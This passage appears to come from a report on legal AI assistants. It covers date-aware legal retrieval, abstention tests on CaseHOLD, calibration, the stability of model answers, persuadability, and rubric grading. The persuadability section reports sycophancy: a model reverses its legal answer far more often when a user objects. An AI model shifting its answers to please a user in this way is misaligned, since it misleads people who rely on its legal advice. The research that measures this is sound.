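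In one of the German questions from Prior and colleagues, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that August allowed such orders. An assistant that applies the current statute will give the wrong answer, even though the text it cites is genuine and official.

Prior and colleagues compared three ways of answering 113 such questions. The models answered from memory, searched the web, or used a retrieval system that found the date in the question and offered only the versions of the law in force on that date. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome.

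| Model | Memory | Web search | Retrieval filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44% |

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so a score of 50 percent from memory is not impressive. Claude's score from memory is low partly because it declined to answer 25 of the questions, as the prompt allowed. Web search was least reliable on older law, probably because search engines favor recent pages.

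A date filter works only if the system picks the right date. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), using Chinese civil cases from around the introduction of the Civil Code in 2021. If a court decides a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016, for example, the older law usually governs. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to name the provisions that applied and the correct version of each. In their reasoning modes, all nine scored above 0.70 when the new code governed and below 0.25 when the old law did.

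The models mostly had the knowledge they needed. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked whether it came from the old law or the new code, the models answered correctly at least 88 percent of the time. Hints about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from under 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.2. Scores on general reasoning tests barely predicted which models would do well, so using a stronger model isn't a safe substitute for checking the dates.

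An AI assistant's memory is also a poor guide to whether a law is in force. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly about 60 percent of the time, and extended reasoning made almost no difference. With reasoning, both exceeded 90 percent when they only had to confirm or reject a version named in the question.

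### Checking the official record

An assistant with access to EUR-Lex can look up much of this instead of inferring it. EUR-Lex (2017) describes color-coded labels for acts that are in force, not yet in force or no longer in force. For acts no longer in force, EUR-Lex (2019) added the end date and a link to the repealing act. The database also records implied repeals, and the researchers used these records to find their examples.

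An act labelled as in force may have changed in part, for example by losing one of its articles, so the assistant also has to read the text as it stood on the relevant date. EUR-Lex offers consolidated versions, which combine an act with its later amendments and corrections. They are convenient to read, but according to EUR-Lex's *Consolidation*, they have no legal effect. Where the exact wording matters, the assistant should compare the consolidated text with the acts published in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette.

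That comparison would also expose a forged threshold. Since 1 July 2013, only the electronic edition of the Official Journal has counted as authentic. According to the *Legal notice* of the Publications Office of the European Union, its CheckLex tool verifies the electronic signatures on these documents, which shows whether anyone has altered them since publication. A valid signature doesn't show that the act is still in force, so the assistant also needs the status record.

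An answer should give the date of the events, the version of the law that applied then, and the date the assistant checked the record. The version may depend on more than one date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that an EU act can enter into force on one day and start to apply on another. For the fishing question, the assistant could say: "On 30 December 1983, Regulation 3624/83 governed saithe and Regulation 198/83 governed herring. I checked EUR-Lex on 5 December 2026." If the assistant had only a copy from another source, it should say that it had not checked the official record.

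The assistant also has to choose the right official record. The United Kingdom kept its own versions of many EU acts when it left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, and it has amended them since. The UK's legislation website publishes the British version of *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), which covers pesticides, while EUR-Lex publishes the EU version. Both have the same title and number, so a farmer in Kent could get the EUR-Lex text, which is current and authentic but doesn't apply to the farm.

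## Choosing a case when none fits

The models that read altered EU regulations had to pick one of four answers even if they distrusted the text. A lawyer looking for a case to cite can also decide that none of the search results supports the point. In *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), Demir used multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions to test whether models reach that conclusion when they should.

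### The CaseHOLD questions

A holding is the legal rule a court applies to the facts to decide a case, and later courts may have to follow it. When American judges cite a case, they often summarize its holding in parentheses, starting with the word "holding". In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) turned these summaries into a set of 53,137 questions called CaseHOLD. Each question shows a passage from an opinion with the summary cut out, and the model must pick it from five options. The four wrong options are real summaries of other cases. Software chose them because their wording resembles the right answer, and the researchers set a limit to exclude near-duplicates.

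In one question, the passage is an argument that restaurants using the Delmonico's name without permission were likely to confuse customers. The right option is about a company that registered a name confusingly similar to a trademark. One wrong option is about a government that failed to buy insurance it had promised.

A law student scored 94 percent on a pilot version. The best model of 2021 scored about 70 out of 100, and Arvin (2025) reported 74 for GPT-4o in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*. Two of the models in Demir's test reached 88 percent.

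### Removing the right holding

Demir added a sixth option, "none," to each of CaseHOLD's 5,314 test questions, to be chosen when the court cited the case for none of the listed holdings. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. The other 3,644 questions kept the right holding.

In the paper's sample question, a court explains that it may not introduce a remedy just because it looks fairer to the appellant in hindsight. It then cites *In re Bernal*. The options, in shortened form, are:

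| Option | Holding |
|---|---|
| A | The Fourth Amendment remedy sought is suppression (excluding evidence) |
| B | The remedy in a case about prison conditions must address actual injuries |
| C | Pursuing a remedy too late is no different from raising a claim too late |
| D | A retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy |
| E | The remedy for a lack of evidence is rendition (the appeals court enters judgment itself) |
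| F | None of these |

Option C is the replacement. All six of the ordinary language models in the test chose it.

The mistake is understandable because the Ninth Circuit's *In re Bernal* (2000), like option C, is about someone who failed to use the right procedure. A company took over a bankrupt woman's student loans after the previous holder had failed to respond to her lawsuit, and then tried to intervene in the case. The court held that the company should have asked to be substituted for the previous holder, which it never did. The court did not hold what option C states, so a brief that cited *Bernal* for that statement would contain a misgrounded citation, as do hundreds of the court filings in Charlotin's database.

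### Models that return probabilities

The six ordinary models are generative, meaning they answer with text, in this case a single letter. Demir compared them with four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. TypeSafe AI released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. Developers also call decision models System One models, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, automatic thinking. According to *TypedBench* (2026), they can choose among up to 255 named options, place something on a scale, or give the probability that a statement is true.

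For the *Bernal* question, a decision model might return 55 percent for F, 30 percent for C and 15 percent for the rest (these numbers are invented). Its answer is F, but the user can see that C was a serious alternative. The user can also change how readily the system abstains, for example by treating any probability above 20 percent for "none" as a reason to check.

The table uses two error rates. A wrong pick means choosing a holding when none of those listed is right, and its rate is a share of the 1,670 such questions. A false abstention means answering "none" when the right holding is listed, and its rate is a share of the other 3,644 questions.

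| Model | Type | Correct on original CaseHOLD | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | $0.035 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | $0.021 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | $0.058 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | $0.659 |
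| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | $0.065 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | $0.234 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | $0.077 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | $0.084 |

A model that was good at finding the right holding was not necessarily good at noticing when it was missing. Perplexity's pplx-decider tied with Gemini on the original questions at about 1/55 of the cost, but it chose many more wrong holdings when the right one was missing.

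Jev chose the fewest wrong holdings, partly because it answered "none" so often. It answered "none" to about 950 questions that had a right answer, compared with about 150 for Gemini. When the right holding was listed, Jev also chose a wrong one more often than Gemini did. Demir's figures imply that Jev gave a wrong holding on about 18 percent of all 5,314 questions and Gemini on about 19 percent, so Jev's additional "none" answers prevented very few wrong citations overall.

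Of the decision models, pplx-decider was the best at distinguishing questions that had a right holding from those that didn't. Given a random question of each kind, it assigned "none" a higher probability on the one without a right holding 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Jev. It still usually picked a holding when none was right, because "none" was rarely its single most likely option. Lowering the threshold for abstaining fixes much of this. With the threshold set so that it wrongly abstains as often as Gemini, pplx-decider catches 57.7 percent of the questions with no right holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2 percent. When matched in the same way to each of the other five generative models, it catches more of these questions than that model does.

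### When a model states its own confidence

A generative model can also report a probability if the user asks for one. In a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and its confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The model picked a holding in 60 percent of the questions where no holding was right, and its confidence in those picks averaged 91 percent.

Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), an independent benchmark on 37 datasets, also found that Jev's choice probabilities were well calibrated.

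GPT-6 Luna's confidence scores were still somewhat informative. When Demir treated every answer below 90 percent confidence as an abstention, wrong picks fell to about the same level as with a check by a decision model. But finding a cutoff that works requires a set of questions with known answers, which most users don't have.

### Deciding when to accept an answer

A wrong citation can lead to a fine, while an unnecessary review takes up a lawyer's time. Demir therefore assigns a penalty of k to each wrong citation and 1 to each unnecessary review, meaning a review where the right holding was among the options. Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrative values.

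Suppose a decision model favors one of the listed holdings. If the user accepts it, the expected cost is k times the chance that it is wrong. If the user sends the question to a person instead, the expected cost is the chance that the right holding is listed. Accepting therefore pays when:

k × P(answer is wrong) < P(right holding is listed)

In an invented example with k = 10, the model assigns 92 percent to one holding, 3 percent to the other holdings together and 5 percent to "none". Accepting has an expected loss of 10 × 0.08 = 0.80, and reviewing has an expected loss of 0.95, so the user should accept. If the figures are 88, 4 and 8 percent, the expected losses are 1.20 for accepting and 0.92 for reviewing, so the user should review. With k = 10, the break-even point always falls between 90 and 91 percent confidence in the chosen holding.

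The rule works only if the probabilities are reliable. GPT-6 Luna's average confidence in its wrong picks was right at that break-even point.

Telling the model the penalty for a wrong choice is a poor substitute for applying the rule to its probabilities. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told the models how many points a wrong choice would lose. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed the rate of wrong choices by less than two percentage points in all six models they tried this on. An explicit instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid worked much better, cutting Gemini 3.0 Flash's wrong choices from 31 to 9 percent on questions the model reliably solved in their original form.

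### Requiring two models to agree

A cheap second model can also check the first model's answers. Demir tried accepting Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option, and sending every disagreement to a person. The table gives the results for 3,720 of the questions and the cost per 100 questions. The last row shows what would happen if a person reviewed every question.

| Policy | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at k = 1 | Cost at k = 5 | Cost at k = 10 |
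|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4% | 3.0% | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4% | 12.7% | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| Review every question | 0% | About 69% | 69 | 69 | 69 |

The agreement check halves the number of wrong citations and adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Gemini. It barely changes the share of questions handled correctly, which is 78.0 percent with the check and 78.5 percent for Gemini alone. If a wrong citation is five times as bad as an unnecessary review, the check is clearly worthwhile.

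At k = 10, however, a lawyer would do better to check everything than to rely on either system. The agreement check beats full review only when k is below about 6, and Gemini alone does so only when k is below about 3.6. Demir found better policies for k = 10, but for most pairs of models they send more than half of the questions to a person. All of these figures depend on the test's design, in which 31 percent of questions have no right answer, and nobody knows how often that happens in real research.

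Arvin's results help explain why the check works. When eight models all agreed on an answer to an original CaseHOLD question, it was right 92 percent of the time. When they split between two answers, accuracy fell to 58 percent. But those questions always included a right answer, while the *Bernal* question did not, and six models chose the same wrong case. Agreement does little to guard against error when the models share a weakness, which may be why it is useful to pair a generative model with a decision model.

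### Training a small model to abstain

Many law firms can't send client documents to an outside service. Demir therefore tested whether Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a firm's own computer, could learn to imitate Jev, a technique called distillation. Demir trained one copy to match Jev's probabilities on 10,000 CaseHOLD questions and another copy on the correct answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong picks | False abstentions | Calibration error |
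|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% | 0.504 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on correct answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 0.023 |
| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.056 |

After about 90 minutes of training on one graphics card, the first copy behaved almost exactly like Jev and was better calibrated. It also learned to refuse good questions, as Jev does. The copy trained on correct answers was much more accurate, so a firm that has the correct answers should use them. Imitating Jev makes sense mainly for tasks without an answer key. Demir describes the first copy as trained without labels, but someone still had to know the right holdings to remove them from the training questions.

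Wrong picks alone are a poor measure of a system. The untrained model made fewer wrong picks than any other model Demir tested because it answered "none" to most questions, whether or not the right holding was among the options.

### How far the results reach

Most of the generative models were small, cheap versions, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting each offered above none. Larger models with more time to reason might do better, but tests in other fields suggest the problem would not disappear. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 194 questions about Arctic research to eight models at high reasoning effort. Removing the right answer raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. However, Astra abstained on 63 percent of the questions even when the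 right answer was listed. It may have been unable to identify many of the right answers, and a model that can't identify the right answer is unlikely to detect that it is missing.

Kim and Jung's mathematics test addresses that objection by also reporting results for only those questions that a model had answered correctly every time in their original form. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10 percent of these, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19 percent. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), Du, Zhao and colleagues replaced the right answer with "none of the above", and 21 of 23 models became less accurate. Jev's score fell from 78 to 66 percent. More reasoning can also make models perform worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six open models with their reasoning versions, which were further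 behind on knowing when to abstain than on answering.

Gemini's lead among the generative models seems to extend beyond law. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash gave false answers least often on all six benchmarks with the right answer deleted, but it still gave them 17 to 54 percent of the time.

Demir's prompt may have raised the rates of wrong picks. It offered "none" as an option but asked which holding the court gave, which implies that one of them is right. Kim and Jung's results suggest that a clear warning would have lowered those rates.

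Demir chose the replacements with software that compared words, which is a crude measure of legal meaning. Some replacements may be so far off the subject that any lawyer would reject them. Others may state nearly the same rule as the holding they replaced, and the test would then penalize a model for a defensible choice. Demir describes no check of the replacements by lawyers and gives no human score for the new version, so nobody knows how many of the 1,670 questions a careful lawyer would get right.

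Legal research rarely involves choosing from six options. The right authority can also be missing in ways this test doesn't cover, for example because a court has overruled it. The models had only the passage that cited the case, not the case itself. An assistant with access to *Bernal* could compare option C with what the Ninth Circuit wrote.

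## Questions on which judges disagree

A lawyer can find out what *In re Bernal* held by reading it. But when three appeals judges read the same briefs and one dissents, more reading may not show who is right. An assistant should convey some doubt about such a question, and how much doubt depends on what its stated confidence is supposed to match.

### Three targets for an open question

The most obvious target is the outcome the court reached. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a lawyer's job is to predict what courts will do. Tax advisers' grades, which estimate the chance of winning a dispute, fit this view. So does the forecasting model in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), which gives probabilities for three possible outcomes of a civil case. A case counts as hard if the record doesn't support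 a confident forecast. These forecasts are useful because disputes often fail to settle when the two sides expect different results. But *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) points out that outcomes can also depend on settlements, appeals and procedural decisions, so a party may win for reasons unrelated to how strong its legal position is.

An assistant could instead aim to match the share of judges on each side. This preserves the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 decision, which is lost when only the outcome is reported.

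An assistant could also aim for the side with the best legal argument, whoever won. In *Hard Cases* (1975), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges must discover the parties' existing rights even when no settled rule decides the case. On this view, reasonable lawyers will often disagree about what those rights are, but a majority of judges can be wrong, and doubt about the answer reflects a lack of knowledge. According to *The Order of Physical Law* (2025), legal scholars now generally believe that some hard questions stay open even when everyone knows the relevant facts and law. An assistant doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on either view it should tell the user that informed judges disagree.

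The three targets can require very different numbers. Suppose an assistant can always tell which party will win in 100 hypothetical appeals, each decided two to one. It should give that party 100 percent to match the outcomes, but 67 percent to match the votes. Suppose also that scholars later conclude that the dissent had the better argument in 20 of the cases. If the assistant can't tell which 20, it should be 80 percent confident in each case that the winner has the better argument.

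The next table adds two weaker assistants, since no real assistant can foresee every outcome. The outcome gap is the difference between an assistant's stated confidence and the share of cases in which it named the winner. The vote gap is the average difference between the probability the assistant gave a party and the share of judges who voted for that party.

| Assistant | Names the winner | Stated confidence | Outcome gap | Vote gap |
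|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees every outcome and is certain | 100 of 100 | 100% | 0 points | 33 points |
| Foresees every outcome but matches the votes | 100 of 100 | 67% | 33 points | 0 points |
| Does slightly better than chance | 54 of 100 | 67% | 13 points | 15 points |
| Flips a coin | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0 points | 17 points |

The coin flipper's answers are useless, but it has no outcome gap and comes almost as close to the judges' votes as the third assistant does.

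The share of judges on one side also differs from the chance of winning before anyone knows who will sit on the panel. Suppose two thirds of the judges on a large court would rule that the home worker from the Department of Labor's example is an employee. If the court picks three of them at random and they vote independently, the chance that at least two favor her is:

(2/3)³ + 3 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 20/27 ≈ 74%

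An assistant could honestly tell her either "about two judges in three would agree with you" or "you have about a 74 percent chance of winning". It should make clear which it means.

### The same question twenty times

Models often answer open questions as if they were settled. In an insurance dispute, US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that the model answered yes without qualification but gave the opposite answer under other prompts.

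A model can give opposite answers to an identically worded question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and change the names because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Each model then had to choose which party should win.

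The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not name the same party all 20 times.

| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

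The o1 model was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions, though the researchers could not set its temperature to zero. Newer models have replaced all four models tested.

A model may give contradictory answers to the same legal question, but a user who asks once sees only one of them and can't tell that the answer varies. The reasoning may not reveal this either. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weighings of the arguments. In a free speech case, for example, the model sometimes found a restriction broader than necessary and sometimes found that it was no broader than necessary.

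Instability also does not measure how open the law is. All 500 questions had divided a panel of judges, yet Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them. If instability tracked legal doubt, the three models should also have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Some of the variation may come from the hardware, since cloud servers can differ slightly in how they round numbers.

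The "unstable" label also covers both firm and weak preferences. A model that favors one party in 95 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of switching at least once in 20 runs and so being counted as unstable, while a model that favors one party in 70 percent of runs is almost certain to switch.

The three models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 percent of answers, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted some questions toward one side, or that the models had similar training. In either case, someone who asked all three and got the same answer would have only weak evidence that a court would agree.

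### How far arguments move a model

People rarely put legal questions to an assistant neutrally, and they may paste in one side's arguments, such as a letter from their own lawyer or the other side's. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of such arguments matters, using 15 split decisions, five each from the US federal appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court.

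Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments. Another 20 models or settings acted as judges. In each trial, a judge saw the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so if argument quality made no difference, each should have won about half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as the departure from an even split:

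p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

All the judges were persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the figure was about 60 to 63 percent. In the most lopsided pairings, the stronger advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

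A model that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones will also split its decisions evenly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two further tests. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they gave the model only an argument against its first answer, either in a fresh prompt or as a user's reply to that answer. The table shows how often selected models changed their answers.

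| Model | Order swapped | One-sided argument, fresh prompt | One-sided argument, as a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The figures for the first three models come from their higher reasoning settings. GPT-5 nano had the lowest average persuadability in the main test, but it changed more than half of its answers when the order changed, so its low score probably reflects inconsistency rather than resistance to persuasion.

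Claude changed its answer five times as often when the same kind of argument came from a user who seemed to disagree. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. So if an assistant changes its answer after a user objects, that doesn't show that the law is unsettled.

The researchers also looked at what made arguments persuasive, and legal content seemed to matter a little. In each of eight pairings, an advocate who had seen the arguments from the real case won 51 to 68 percent of the time against the same advocate without them. Judges were also generally harder to persuade on Irish cases than on American ones. If models know less Irish law, as the researchers assume, this suggests that they respond to legal substance they can recognize. But with five cases per country, the difference could come from the cases themselves.

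The number of arguments had a small effect that varied by model. The Qwen models favored the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the side that made fewer. Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose, perhaps because advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them.

Human opinion offers only a rough check on these preferences. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on which was more persuasive in 100 of them. Both graduates, like the model judges, rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did.

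A judge should be somewhat persuadable, since one who never responds to argument isn't giving the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis don't propose a correct level of persuadability and didn't test human judges for comparison. The changes caused by swapping the order are easier to criticize, because order has no legal significance.

### Matching the judges' votes

The European Court of Human Rights publishes how many of its judges voted each way, so researchers can compare a model's probabilities with the votes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S et al., 2024) collected the votes from about 11,000 cases and trained a classifier based on LegalBERT, a small language model, to predict from the facts whether the court would find a violation of each right the applicant invoked. Only about 7 percent of these decisions were split. In the seven-judge panels that hear many of the cases,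 about 60 percent of the split votes had a single dissenter.

The researchers tried two ways of improving the classifier's probabilities. Temperature scaling divides its raw scores by a constant, here 5.5, which pulls the probabilities toward 50 percent. The second method trains the classifier on vote shares, so that a 5–2 decision counts as 71 percent instead of a plain yes. The table shows the expected calibration error against the outcomes and the average gap from the judges' votes, in percentage points.

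| Version | Calibration error | Vote gap, unanimous decisions | Vote gap, split decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 25 | 41 |
| With temperature scaling | 3 | 37 | 28 |
| Trained on vote shares | 22 | 25 | 41 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the classifier's calibration error but moved its predictions further from the judges' votes on unanimous decisions, which made up 93 percent of the test. The classifier was often wrong, so it needed to be less confident, but lower confidence was a worse match for unanimous votes. If seven judges all find a violation and a model can't predict their decision, 60 percent may accurately express the model's uncertainty, but it would wrongly suggest that the judges were divided.

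Xu and colleagues think the scaling narrowed the gap on split decisions simply by flattening the probabilities, without helping the classifier recognize which cases would divide the court. Training on vote shares hardly helped, perhaps because so few of the examples were split.

Disagreements between judges also reflect factors other than unclear law. Judges disagreed more when the applicant was from a vulnerable group and when the state involved ranked high on a democracy index. They disagreed slightly less in what the court calls "key cases", which often raise new legal issues. The court may prefer to give that label to decisions on which its judges agreed.

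The study shows that the two targets can diverge, but it offers little evidence about current assistants. The 2024 classifier could only return probabilities for fixed outcomes, whereas an assistant can explain why judges might disagree.

### A model more uniform than judges

Newer models can be very consistent on questions that divide judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 an invented case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger suffers $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm in a car accident. Kansas law, as described in the materials, caps damages for such harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

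In half the versions, the case is in a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time. The expected answer required the cap in 46 percent of the judges' cases, but only 31 percent of the judges applied it, so they seem to have disliked it. Older models varied more. GPT-4.1, for example, gave the expected answer half the time.

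Posner and Saran question whether the judges' departures were all errors. The South Dakota test lists several connections to consider, including where the injury happened. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there, and considered the shared home state trivial by comparison. GPT-5 took the same side in all 100 South Dakota runs. If that judge's reading is reasonable, GPT-5's answers were perfectly stable on an open question that divided federal judges. Departures from the Wyoming rule are much harder to defend this way, though the judges had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

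An assistant can follow the usual reading of a standard and still tell the user that a judge has discretion, which in the passenger's case could be worth $500,000.

### Finding the words that cause the disagreement

Comparing different models can reveal an ambiguity that rerunning one model would not. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine models to turn ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. Each tree breaks a provision into yes-or-no conditions, joined by words such as "and" and "or", that lead to a single legal result. Another model matched the conditions across the trees. Software then searched for combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results, and a model turned selected combinations into short stories for a lawyer to read.

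About half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough matching structure to compare gave different results on at least one combination of facts. Similar-looking trees were not much more likely to agree.

One of the stories concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. A company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. The system is banned under four models' trees and allowed under four others'. The disagreement comes from an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric data and law enforcement. Four models treated any categorizing of biometric data for law enforcement as exempt, while the other four also required that the data be lawfully acquired. Vernie and Grabmair report that the European Commission's guidelines and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also differ on how to read the exception.

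An assistant could tell the company that its product's legality may depend on whether the requirement of lawful acquisition applies to police use. This is more useful to a lawyer than a changed answer or a bare percentage, because it identifies the disputed words and the facts that make them matter.

Disagreement between models doesn't prove that the law is ambiguous, however. In another story, about unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5 reached a different result because it mistakenly joined two conditions with "and" where either one was enough. The method also can't detect errors that all the models share. And because the models saw only the text of each provision, without guidelines or court decisions, some of their disagreements may concern points that a court has already settled. A lawyer still has to read each case and decide why the models disagreed.

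### Whether assistants disclose a split

No published test appears to measure directly whether assistants tell users about a split between courts. One of the closest is the 2024 study of commercial research tools by Magesh and colleagues, which included ten questions on points that divide the federal circuits. One asked whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove intent in order to convict someone of harboring undocumented immigrants. Because the question specifies the circuit, a tool could answer correctly without mentioning that other circuits disagree.

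The newer *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 413 research questions written by lawyers, along with web search and a case-law database. An answer passed only if it met every item on a lawyer's checklist and its citations were verified. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a pass rate of 42.9 percent. Across all the models, the pass rate was lower on questions that required combining several authorities or resolving a conflict between them (20.4 percent) than on the rest (29.9 percent). The test included only questions with objective answers. It did not measure whether models admit uncertainty when they should, which the researchers leave to future work.

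A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask an assistant whether pickle pickers are employees under the Fair Labor Standards Act, without saying where the farm is. A good answer would mention the conflicting decisions of the Sixth and Seventh Circuits and ask for the farm's location. The test would also need questions on which all the circuits agree, because otherwise an assistant that always claimed a split would get a perfect score.

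## How experts grade legal answers and readers take them

A multiple-choice test gives an assistant no credit for explaining why judges disagree about pickle pickers or for asking where the farm is. Graders have to read the whole answer to reward either one. They usually score it with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and which errors it should avoid, each worth a set number of points.

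### PRBench

The data company Scale AI released PRBench, a large public rubric test for law and finance, in November 2025. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe 500 legal tasks, which people with law degrees based on their own work and on questions from clients. Each task has its own rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, and the legal rubrics contain 9,092 criteria in all. The weights run from −10 for a severe error to +10 for something essential. An AI model, o4-mini, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is:

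Score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

In one task, a lawyer's client in New Hampshire filmed a police officer from his own driveway and faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. An answer earns 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) as the prevailing law in the First Circuit, which includes New Hampshire, and 8 for recognizing what the state's supreme court has said about intent. *Glik* doesn't bind the state court that will hear the charge, because state courts need not follow a federal appeals court. But no criterion covers this, so an answer could earn full marks while presenting persuasive authority as binding.

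One of the eight categories of legal criteria is "Handling Uncertainty". Answers do well in it by stating their assumptions, asking follow-up questions about the facts, or explaining how the law would apply to different sets of facts. This covers cases where the user has left out information, but the definition doesn't mention courts that disagree or rules that are about to change. The wiretapping task has no criterion in this category, while a sample finance task has one, worth 7 points, for stating at least five key assumptions behind a plan to keep enough liquid assets in a crisis.

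GPT-5 scored highest in both law and finance on Handling Uncertainty, which includes dealing with missing facts, but Scale AI calls the category a clear weak point for all five models in its summary. It published the category scores as a chart, without figures. Disclaimers belong to a separate category, "Risk & Ethical Disclosure", in which Grok 4 Fast led the legal results by a large margin.

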